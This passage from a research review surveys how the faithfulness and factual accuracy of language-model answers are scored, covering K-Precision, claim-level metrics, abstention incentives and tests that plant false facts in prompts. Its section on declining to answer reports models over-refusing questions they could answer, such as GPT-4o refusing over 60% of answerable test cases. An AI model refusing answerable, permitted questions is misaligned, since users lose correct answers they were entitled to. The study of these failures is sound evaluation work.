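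Much of the discrepancy comes from paraphrase. "Canada has its capital in Ottawa" says the same as the example passage, but the passage lacks three of its six tokens ("has", "its" and "in"). Its K-Precision is therefore 0.5, lower than the 0.56 for the answer with the unsupported population figure. A full sentence needs connecting words, and a model may also use synonyms, change a verb's tense or repeat parts of the question. An answer that copies a phrase from the passage avoids these mismatches. Flan-T5's training on short answers would have encouraged such copying, so its high score reflects its style as well as its faithfulness. Scoring atomic claims avoids this particular problem because it checks statements instead of words.

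K-Precision also depends on how much text is in the prompt. When the models answered from eight retrieved passages instead of only the correct one, GPT-3.5's score on Natural Questions rose from 65.5 to 81.5 and Llama-2's from 69.4 to 83.3. Flan-T5's lead over GPT-3.5 shrank from 28.5 points to 15.1. The answers differed between the tests, but a likely reason for much of the rise in scores is that a longer source contains more of the common words that any answer uses.

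The score can also miss serious errors. Asked how fast dragonflies fly, GPT-3.5 gave a top speed of around 30 miles per hour and a cruising speed of 10 to 15. The passage gives a top speed of 22 to 34 and a cruising speed of 9.9. The annotators marked the answer as partially supported, but the altered numbers lower its score only slightly because much of its wording matches the passage. Short answers can be unfaithful too. One question was when graphite replaced lead in pencils, but according to the passage, pencils never contained lead. Flan-T5 answered "1835", which the annotators marked as not supported at all.

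K-Precision's correlation with the annotators' faithfulness verdicts was 49.8. GPT-4, asked whether an answer used only information from the passage, reached 55.0, while GPT-3.5, given the same task, reached 23.9. An older score, the F1 between the answer and the passage, had a correlation of −10.3. It penalises an answer for leaving out most of the passage, even though any direct answer to a question will leave most of it out.

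These correlations are moderate, but K-Precision's is better than it looks. The human verdicts were binary, with 85.3% of answers judged faithful. If *p* is the share of faithful answers, a graded score without ties can reach a correlation of at most √(3p(1 − p)), or about 61 on this scale, even if it ranks every faithful answer above every unfaithful one. Ties can raise that limit. GPT-4's yes-or-no verdicts could in principle reach a correlation of 100, so its 55.0 is not directly comparable with K-Precision's 49.8.

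So K-Precision can be useful for ranking answers even though it can't be used to tell whether a particular answer is faithful. Ispas and colleagues found the same pattern on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-3.5 answered each question once with the page and once without it, and human annotators picked the more faithful answer. K-Precision ranked that answer higher in 96% of pairs. But many of the less faithful answers scored near the middle of the scale, overlapping with the more faithful ones, so no cut-off would separate the two groups cleanly.

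Human ratings of stronger models also show a small loss of faithfulness. In *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), three annotators rated each answer by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B in conversations about supplied passages, using a scale from 1 to 4. On 152 questions that the passages answered at least in part, both models averaged 3.5 for faithfulness. They averaged 3.8 and 3.9 for appropriateness, meaning relevance to the question. Answers that people had written or corrected averaged 3.8 for both qualities.

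Katsis and colleagues also used a version of K-Precision that compares words by meaning, using numerical representations from BERT, an older language model, so that synonyms count as partial matches. They report that it correlates well with human ratings of faithfulness, although a similar measure had a correlation of only 23.1 in the study by Adlakha and colleagues. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition on answering from passages, in which the BERT-based version is part of the official score.

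### Declining to answer when the passage is no help

If the passage doesn't contain the answer, a model that keeps strictly to its source should say so. Adlakha and colleagues tested this by giving models a passage that the search system had ranked just below the top thousand, which was likely to be loosely related to the question but useless for answering it. Flan-T5 and Alpaca never declined to answer under the original prompt, so the team added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the answer was not in the passages and could not be inferred from them. They then repeated the test with the right passage to see whether the instruction made the models decline too often.

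The table gives the percentage of questions that each model declined.

| Model | Natural Questions, irrelevant passage | Natural Questions, right passage | HotpotQA, irrelevant | HotpotQA, right | TopiOCQA, irrelevant | TopiOCQA, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 92.0 | 24.8 | 77.1 | 1.6 | 40.8 | 7.7 |
| Alpaca | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4 | 47.4 | 98.2 | 25.5 | 88.2 | 31.8 |
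| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 97.8 | 57.8 | 97.7 | 61.5 | 79.1 | 52.4 |

GPT-3.5 declined to answer almost every question in Natural Questions when given an irrelevant passage, and nearly half when given the right one. A model that always declined would score 100 in every column, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either figure alone. On Natural Questions that difference is 67 points for Flan-T5, 51 for GPT-3.5 and 40 for Llama-2. GPT-3.5 has the largest difference on TopiOCQA, the only set that the study does not report as part of Flan-T5's training. Some refusals with the right passage may have been justified, because annotators found that the passage designated as right was sometimes irrelevant.

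The instruction had a similar effect when the models worked from retrieved passages. On Natural Questions items where the search had found the right passage, GPT-3.5 declined to answer 39.01% of the time with the instruction and 2.18% without it. Its recall on the whole set fell from 57.98 to 34.10, while its K-Precision rose from 81.50 to 96.27. Part of that rise came from the scoring, because the team treated "I don't know" as an extra passage, so refusals counted as faithful. Llama-2's K-Precision fell from 83.26 to 76.46 because it often explained its refusals, and the explanations added no facts but used words that were not in the passages.

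Later models make similar mistakes. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered 100 questions from Natural Questions and their passages to produce 1,600 test cases. Some had a defect that made them unanswerable, such as a contradiction or a missing fact, while others had a minor flaw that a competent model should be able to work around. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the cases it should have refused, but refused over 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other (correlation −0.78). At every size tested, OLMo-2 models trained with DPO chose the correct kind of refusal more often than those with only instruction tuning.

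How hard an abstention test is depends heavily on what replaces the right passage. In the 2026 competition, none of the 97 unanswerable questions came with a passage. Bondarenko and colleagues, who won, replaced their system's output with a fixed refusal whenever the passage was missing. They point out that this shortcut would not work in practice, where a search usually returns something irrelevant rather than nothing.

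Whether a refusal is a mistake also depends on the standard. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models given ten irrelevant passages often refused questions they could answer correctly with no passages. They call this over-refusal, because the user loses a correct answer. Adlakha and colleagues would count the same refusal as ideal, because the passages did not support an answer.

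### Why the leaderboard shows the opposite gap

Adlakha and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are more often correct than Flan-T5 but less faithful. Hong and colleagues' leaderboard suggested almost the reverse, that tuning improves faithfulness more reliably than factual correctness. Both findings can hold because the leaderboard compares tuned models with their base models, while Adlakha and colleagues compare tuned models with one another.

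Correctness also means something different in the two settings. Most of the leaderboard's losses in factuality come from closed-book questions, whereas this study's prompts contain passages in which a model can often find the answer. GPT-3.5's good results show that it can use a supplied text, but they are little evidence of how well it would answer without one.

The scoring rules also penalise long answers on different measures. On the leaderboard, exact match can mark a wordy but correct answer wrong, which lowers the model's factuality score. Here, recall ignores the extra words when testing correctness, but K-Precision counts many of them against faithfulness.

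The trade-off between correctness and faithfulness is also less consistent than the conclusion suggests. On HotpotQA, Flan-T5 scores higher than GPT-3.5 in both recall (71.28 to 66.77) and K-Precision (92.1 to 81.4), though Flan-T5 had trained on that dataset. Annotators judged 80% of answers correct and 85.3% fully supported, so their judgements don't show an overall lack of faithfulness either. The percentages come from different samples and prompts, so they don't establish that answers are supported more often than they are correct. Still, the evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from K-Precision.

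## Checking answers claim by claim, and the results for current systems

Researchers can avoid K-Precision's problem with paraphrases by splitting an answer into atomic claims (short statements that each carry one piece of information) and checking each claim separately. The score depends heavily on the text they check against, so a completely true answer can score 1 against its source and 0.5 against a reference answer.

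### How an answer becomes a score

A sentence can be partly right, which is why Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, score claims instead. They asked ChatGPT and two other systems for biographies of 183 people. The average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 claims, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. A language model drafted a list of claims for each biography, annotators corrected the list, and other annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. The team also built an automatic version, which searches Wikipedia for relevant passages and asks a language model whether they support the claim. If *A* is the set of claims in answer *y*, the score is a simple share:

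f(y) = (number of claims in A that the knowledge source supports) / |A|

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so refusals count neither for nor against it.

The same calculation can measure faithfulness if the knowledge source is the passage in the prompt. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes software that does this with two prompts to a language model. In response to the first, the model turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. The second contains those statements and the passage, and the model gives a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the passage supports each statement. Faithfulness is F = |V| / |S|, where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the passage supports.

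Es and colleagues tested this on pairs of ChatGPT answers, one written with the relevant Wikipedia page and one without it. In 95% of pairs, RAGAS picked the answer that people had judged more faithful, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. Such pairs are fairly easy to judge, and K-Precision did about as well on similar ones.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses Google instead of Wikipedia, so it can check answers on a much wider range of topics. It extracts the claims, rewrites them so that each makes sense on its own, and drops those it classifies as irrelevant. For each remaining claim, a language model writes five search queries one at a time, taking earlier results into account, and then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, point out that SAFE uses only the short extracts returned by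 a search. It can therefore reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that SAFE also extracts too many claims. In one of their examples, a single statement about a museum counts four times because SAFE splits it into overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is among the best Napoleonic museums in the world. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe events or states that evidence could confirm or refute, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim as written and uses a language model to judge whether the top results, at most ten, support it. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

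Claims often fail these checks without being shown to be false. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of them, contradicted 2.8% and left the other 42% undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as "unsupported", so the search results contradicted only about one in 16 of the unsupported claims in this sample.

### One answer, several scores

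RAGAS has another score, called factual correctness, which compares the answer with a reference answer instead of the source. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, describe it as an F1 score that counts statements instead of words. Let TP be the number of claims that appear in both the answer and the reference, FP the number that appear only in the answer, and FN the number that appear only in the reference:

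F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a user asks who built the Eiffel Tower and for what event. The reference answer, "Gustave Eiffel's company, for the 1889 World's Fair", contains two claims. The prompt also has a longer passage about the tower, and the model's answer includes six claims from that passage.

| Claim in the answer | In the passage | In the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower | Yes | Yes |
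| The company built it for the 1889 World's Fair | Yes | Yes |
| Work began in 1887 | Yes | No |
| The tower is made of wrought iron | Yes | No |
| It stands on the Champ de Mars | Yes | No |
| It is 330 metres tall | Yes | No |

Faithfulness is 6/6, or 1. For factual correctness, there are two true positives, four false positives and no false negatives, so precision is 2/6, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 4/8, or 0.5. The answer is entirely true and covers everything in the reference, but its correctness score is halved because four of its six claims are not in the reference.

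F1@K, the score that SAFE introduced and VeriScore also uses, treats length differently. It checks claims against outside evidence and gives credit for supported claims up to a target number, K. For an answer with |C| claims, of which S have support:

- Precision P = S / |C|
- Recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the models' answers on a given kind of task. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also uses VeriScore but sets K to the median number of supported claims, which can't be higher and will usually be lower. A lower K makes full recall easier to reach, so F1@K figures from the two papers are not comparable.

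The next table gives the scores for shorter and longer versions of the Eiffel Tower answer if K is 4 and a web search supports every true claim and no false one.

| Version of the answer | Faithfulness | Precision (reference) | Recall (reference) | F1 (reference) | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First claim only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Both claims in the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
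| All six claims | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All six, plus two true claims not in the passage | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| All six, plus two false claims not in the passage | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.86 |

Precision and faithfulness don't measure omissions, so the one-claim answer gets a perfect score on both. Recall is unaffected by additions. F1 against a short reference drops by the same amount whether an addition is true or false. F1@K distinguishes true additions from false ones, but it gives the two-claim answer a lower score for having fewer than K claims, even though the user asked for only those two.

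Precision also tends to fall as an answer goes on. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less often supported than those near the beginning in all three of the 2023 systems they tested. They suggest that models start with the best-documented facts, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

### How extra claims affect measured correctness

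The Eiffel Tower answer is invented, but real answers often have the same problem. *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) generated 1,500 questions from documents on military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering, then used GPT-5 to identify why answers to them fell short of full marks for correctness. The most frequent reason by far was "over-specificity", meaning more detail than the reference contained, which GPT-5 found in 71.3% of these answers. It found fabricated facts in 6.1% and inconsistency with the supplied text in 8.3%. Over-specificity also accounted for the vast majority of problems in answers that lost only a few marks, scoring above 0.75.

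The study's design made this likely. GPT-4o-mini wrote each reference from a single passage, but drew on several retrieved passages when it answered the questions. Gao and colleagues had also tuned their correctness score to match human ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning. Adding details to a sentence makes it less similar to the original, even when every detail is true.

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, measure the extra material directly. Their benchmark has 22,066 questions about British government services, each with a reference answer that a language model wrote from a page on the government website gov.uk. If the reference contains K claims and the model's answer contains K̂, verbosity is the difference:

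ΔK = K̂ − K

All eleven models made more claims than the reference did, on average from 5.4 more for Gemini 3 Flash to 16.6 more for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models had no source text and almost never declined to answer.

Majithia and colleagues also report F1@K, but they set K to the number of claims in the reference and count a claim as supported only if the reference supports it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had both the highest average score, 0.87, and the highest verbosity, which is hard to reconcile with a measure that should penalize long answers. Since recall can't exceed 1, an average of 0.87 requires an average precision of at least 77%. If each claim in the reference could support only one claim in the answer, an answer with 16.6 extra claims would need a reference of roughly 57 claims to reach that precision, but the references average 499 characters, far too short for that many claims. Some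 of the extra claims were repetitions, but the judge, a small model called Llama-3.1-8B, probably also counted many claims as supported that the reference does not contain.

When Majithia and colleagues showed the models three sample answers to imitate, six models became less verbose, but F1@K fell for five of the six. The shorter answers may have left out facts that the reference contains, or the judge may have been giving credit for extra content in the longer answers. Majithia and colleagues call the relationship between verbosity and F1@K indeterminate.

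One of the two RAGAS scores can also rise after training while the other falls. Roychowdhury and colleagues instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on questions and answers about telecommunications standards, then tested it on further questions with either the right passage or a wrong one in the prompt.

| | Faithfulness, before to after | Factual correctness, before to after |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage | 0.91 to 0.89 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
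| Wrong passage | 0.71 to 0.58 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

When given the wrong passage, the tuned model relied more on knowledge stored in its parameters, which made it right more often but less faithful to the passage. Hong and colleagues suggested the reverse pattern. The difference probably comes from the tuning data, which covered the same documents as the test and so taught the model relevant facts. The model may also have learnt to write answers in the form of the references, which would raise its F1 score.

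### Recent systems answering from documents

Frontier models can do well on conventional scores and poorly on faithfulness. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) describes a Georgia Tech team's entry in a competition on answering scientific questions from ten supplied documents. The team gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the full documents, while its baseline system selected the most relevant passages and gave those to Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model. The organisers scored citation precision (the share of cited documents that were relevant) and word overlap with hidden reference answers. The team calculated the RAGAS scores itself, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

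| System | Word overlap | Citation precision | Faithfulness to all ten documents | Faithfulness to the cited documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B baseline | 0.132 | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.188 | 0.904 | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.169 | 1.000 | 0.553 | 0.528 |

Every document Claude cited was relevant, but the judge found support in them for only about half of Claude's claims. Michaels and Johnson conclude that both frontier models answered mainly from parametric knowledge.

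That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The test had only 47 questions and one judge, whose verdicts the team had not checked against human ones. The tasks also differed, since the frontier models worked from whole documents while Gemma received passages already chosen for relevance. The prompt asked for a synthesis across passages, and claims that combine passages may be harder for a judge to match to the text. The low scores do show that an answer can cite the right document and still make claims that don't come from it.

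Google's FACTS benchmark has separate scores for grounding, which is faithfulness to a supplied document, and for closed-book questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these results for three models released in 2025:

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |

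The models differ by at most 7.5 points in grounding but by 46 on closed-book questions, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other. If a single unsupported claim makes a whole response fail, a model with a grounding score of 69% could have far fewer than 31% of its claims unsupported.

HalluHard checks both citations and claims. It has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The prompts include an instruction to cite a source for factual statements. Outside programming, a claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or is wrong, or if the source doesn't support the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that are hallucinations. At most five verifiable claims are taken at random from each response,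 so that long responses don't count for more than short ones. Like any precision score, the rate doesn't measure what a response leaves out.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so there the judge looks for invented packages and functions. One such error makes the whole response a hallucination, and the denominator is the number of responses. Longer programs have more chances to fail under this rule. The published average combines the four subjects equally, even though it mixes a share of claims with a share of responses. These are the hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

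| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

These results date from February 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models. The questions are also deliberately hard. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family hallucinates at rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without web search.

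When models can search, most of the remaining failures are citations to sources that do not support the claim. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with search cited a wrong or non-existent source for 6.4% of claims, but the source did not support the claim in 51.6% of cases. For Claude the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have cited papers they had not read in full.

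Longer answers did not always have higher error rates. On the legal questions, raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from none to high increased the number of claims checked from 1,267 to 1,477, and the hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. For Claude, going from low to high effort increased the number of claims from 1,184 to 1,454 and left the rate almost unchanged. The extra reasoning may have offset any harm from length, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length.

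The judge in HalluHard reads full web pages and PDFs, which makes it somewhat more reliable than SAFE. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. All three figures come from just ten responses containing about 120 claims.

### What an abstention is worth

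The scoring rule affects whether an unsure model scores higher by guessing or by abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training would produce errors even if the training data contained none, and that common benchmarks make the problem worse by rewarding guesses. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. All three answered, and none gave the right title or year.

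Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining has a score of 0. The model should guess, and the same is true however small its chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead costs a point, the expected score of guessing becomes:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

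Abstaining is now better. In general, if the penalty for a wrong answer is λ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

F1@K creates a similar incentive in long answers, because a refusal scores 0, the same as an answer with no supported claims. An answer with one supported claim out of ten scores 0.1 if K is 10, which is more than a refusal would score. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (|C| + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1@K. For example, an answer with six supported claims out of eight scores 0.6 when K is 12, so adding a claim with a 31% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. A model that maximised this score would write longer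 and less accurate answers until it had K supported claims.

Whether models guess also depends on the question. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented subjects. In art and research, where they could compare the two directly, models were more likely to abstain when the artwork or paper was invented than when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a model usually having seen traces of a real but obscure item, which gives a guess some chance of being right.

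Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, respond to Kalai's argument with a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 closed-book questions with short answers, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, the two main measures are:

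- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Here a hallucination is a wrong answer, whereas in HalluHard it can be a true claim with a citation that doesn't support it. The denominator also leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% doesn't mean that 81% of its answers were wrong. The last column below shows wrong answers as a share of all questions.

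| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | about 49% | about 31% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | about 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | about 22% |

At the November 2025 launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Claude Haiku 4.5, but it guessed much more often, so by this calculation its index was lower, at about −10 compared with about −6 for Haiku.

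Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the index. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, although the model still gives 20 wrong answers. The index rises from 20 to 40.

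## Tests in which the supplied text contradicts the model's knowledge

When a passage is true, an answer that repeats it is both faithful and correct, so the answer doesn't show whether the model relied on the passage or on what it learned in training. To separate the two, researchers first ask questions without a source and keep the facts that the model gets right. Then they put a false version of each fact in the prompt, ask again, and record which version the model gives. If the prompt contains "The capital of France is London", the faithful answer is London and the correct one is Paris. Most of these tests ask for a word, a "yes" or an option letter, which leaves little room for long answers to distort the scores.

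The usual measure is the context-following rate. Let *C* be the number of answers that agree with the prompt and *M* the number that agree with the model's parametric knowledge:

Context-following rate = C / (C + M)

The rate excludes answers that fit neither version. If a model follows the prompt 40 times, answers from its own knowledge 40 times and gives some other answer 20 times, its rate is 50%.

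### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They took 3,462 facts from PopQA, chose a false alternative for each and phrased it in 19 ways, which gave 65,778 test items. The phrasings include plain assertions, appeals to authority, rumours and statements that address the model as if it were a child.

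Each item has two questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. A model follows the false statement in the prompt if it answers "no" and then "yes", and keeps to its knowledge if it answers "yes" and then "no". Asking both questions prevents a general bias towards "no" from being counted as either behaviour. The team also asked both questions without the false statement and dropped, for each model, the items it got wrong. They excluded two small base models that were right on fewer than 10% of the facts, which left 16 models and seven complete pairs.

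Base models generally accepted the falsehood at least as often as their tuned versions did. The difference was particularly large for the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and for Gemma3-12B. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version accepted the falsehood 18.1% more often than its base. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the prompt less than smaller ones.

Du and colleagues suggest that tuning lowers the rate because it teaches models to attend more closely to instructions in the prompt, but that would seem to raise the rate. Perhaps tuned models read some of the phrasings more carefully. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't state that London is the capital, so a model can answer "Paris" without contradicting it. Reports of somebody's belief and statements with "might" were among the least persuasive phrasings. In the three models with large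 differences, the gap was widest for the items that varied how certain the speaker sounded. A lower rate on such items isn't clearly a loss of faithfulness. The filter also selected known facts separately for each model, so the test was not quite the same for the two versions in a pair.

### A bare statement and a coherent passage

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, used fewer phrasings but also examined the models' internal workings. They tested three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and their tuned versions, which had also had preference training. They gave each model a false fact, either as a single sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or as a short passage with invented evidence for it, such as Messi's career in the NBA. The model then had to complete a sentence about the same fact. They kept only facts whose true and false answers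 were each a single token, which left 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Most were about athletes and their sports.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in per cent.

| Model | Bare statement, base | Bare statement, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
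| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Without the passage, tuning cut acceptance of the statement by 41 to 50 points. With the passage, acceptance before and after tuning differed by 12 points for Qwen and at most 3 for the other two. Some tuned models also more often gave neither answer, but this explains little of the change. For Gemma, such replies rose only from 0 to 48 out of 870.

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to accept unsupported contradictions but leaves them susceptible to well-written ones. The design doesn't quite establish this, because the two prompts differ in more than coherence. The coherent passage repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with an explicit question, while the bare version gives the false sentence once and then begins it again. A base model may complete the second sentence by copying the first, as it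 would with any repetitive text, without treating it as evidence. All the models also received plain text, without the chat markers normally used with tuned models. The paper describes no check that each model could recall the true facts, so some of the false answers may not have conflicted with the model's knowledge.

### What tuning changes inside the model

The internal analysis concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the point where the model predicts the next one. Earlier work had identified "context heads", which push the model towards the answer in the prompt, and "memory heads", which push it towards the answer from training, though many heads do some of both. Pandere and colleagues wanted to know whether tuning makes the model use a new set of heads or changes the influence of the existing ones.

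They ranked the heads by how much a small change in each one's output would shift the model between the true and false answers. The base and tuned versions had eight or nine of their top ten heads in common when the prompt was a bare statement, and eight to ten when it included a passage.

A ranking shows only that a head is associated with the choice, so the team also replaced the output of the five strongest context heads with its average, which removes what those heads contribute about the particular prompt. In the base models, acceptance of the falsehood fell by 31 points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma. In the tuned models it fell by 10, 12 and 34 points, partly because they accepted the falsehood less often to begin with. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average. With the five context heads disabled, both versions of Gemma accepted the falsehood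 roughly 3 or 4% of the time, so the same few heads account for nearly all of its copying from the prompt before and after tuning.

This suggests that tuning weakens an existing mechanism rather than removing it, which fits with the tuned models' tendency to accept passages. It doesn't explain why tuning has this effect. The pattern may also be less stable than the overlap implies, because *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which heads switched between the two roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

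### An earlier study with the opposite result

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, found that tuned models were more likely to accept falsehoods. They tested four pairs of base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. The tuned Llama and Qwen models had also had preference training. The measure is the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the paragraph but answered with the paragraph's wrong option after reading it. Unlike the context-following rate, it includes all other answers in the denominator.

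The team put the paragraph in the same message as the question, in a separate message from the user, or in a message written as if the assistant had supplied it. These are the results for the questions from Natural Questions, in per cent, from base to tuned:

| Model | With the question | Separate user message | Assistant's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.9 to 67.1 | 52.3 to 77.3 | 66.4 to 47.0 |
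| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 to 88.2 | 52.7 to 92.4 | 65.9 to 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 to 79.2 | 68.6 to 84.6 | 78.7 to 86.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.8 to 54.6 | 54.6 to 84.3 | 62.4 to 82.9 |

Han and colleagues base their argument mainly on the order of the three placements. All four base models were most susceptible to the assistant's message, but after tuning, three of the four were most susceptible to a separate message from the user. The difference in rates is at least as striking. Across all three question sets, the tuned model was more susceptible than its base model in 23 of the 24 comparisons in which the user supplied the paragraph, by about 19 points on average.

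Some of that increase may come from the test's format. The tuned models were prompted with their own chat markers, but the base models were given improvised role labels. A base model that handles this layout poorly will choose the planted option less reliably. Because the questions are multiple-choice, a lucky guess also counts as prior knowledge.

A more important difference is that Han and colleagues told the models to choose the correct answer "based on the document", while neither of the 2026 studies told the models which source to use. A tuned model that picks the false option in Han and colleagues' test is following its instructions, as instruction tuning is meant to make it do. The length of the text may also matter, since the models in that test read an argued paragraph, which Pandere and colleagues found persuasive even after tuning. However, Pandere and colleagues' base models already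 accepted almost every passage, so their test could not show tuning raising the rate. The studies disagree about whether tuning makes a model easier to mislead, but they measured two different things, trust in an unexplained statement and obedience to an instruction to use a document.

### How much the instruction matters

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, varied the instruction while keeping the falsehood the same. Five tuned models answered 100 PopQA questions, each with one false sentence presented as a document. When told to use only the document, the models gave the false answer almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3.

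Han and colleagues also tried warning models to rely on their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On Natural Questions, the warning reduced GPT-4o's average susceptibility by 69% and GPT-4o mini's by 20%, but barely affected the four open models. The paper calls these reductions percentage points, but GPT-4o's average started at only about 44%, so they must be relative changes. In both studies, the most resistant models were proprietary ones that followed the instruction to resist.

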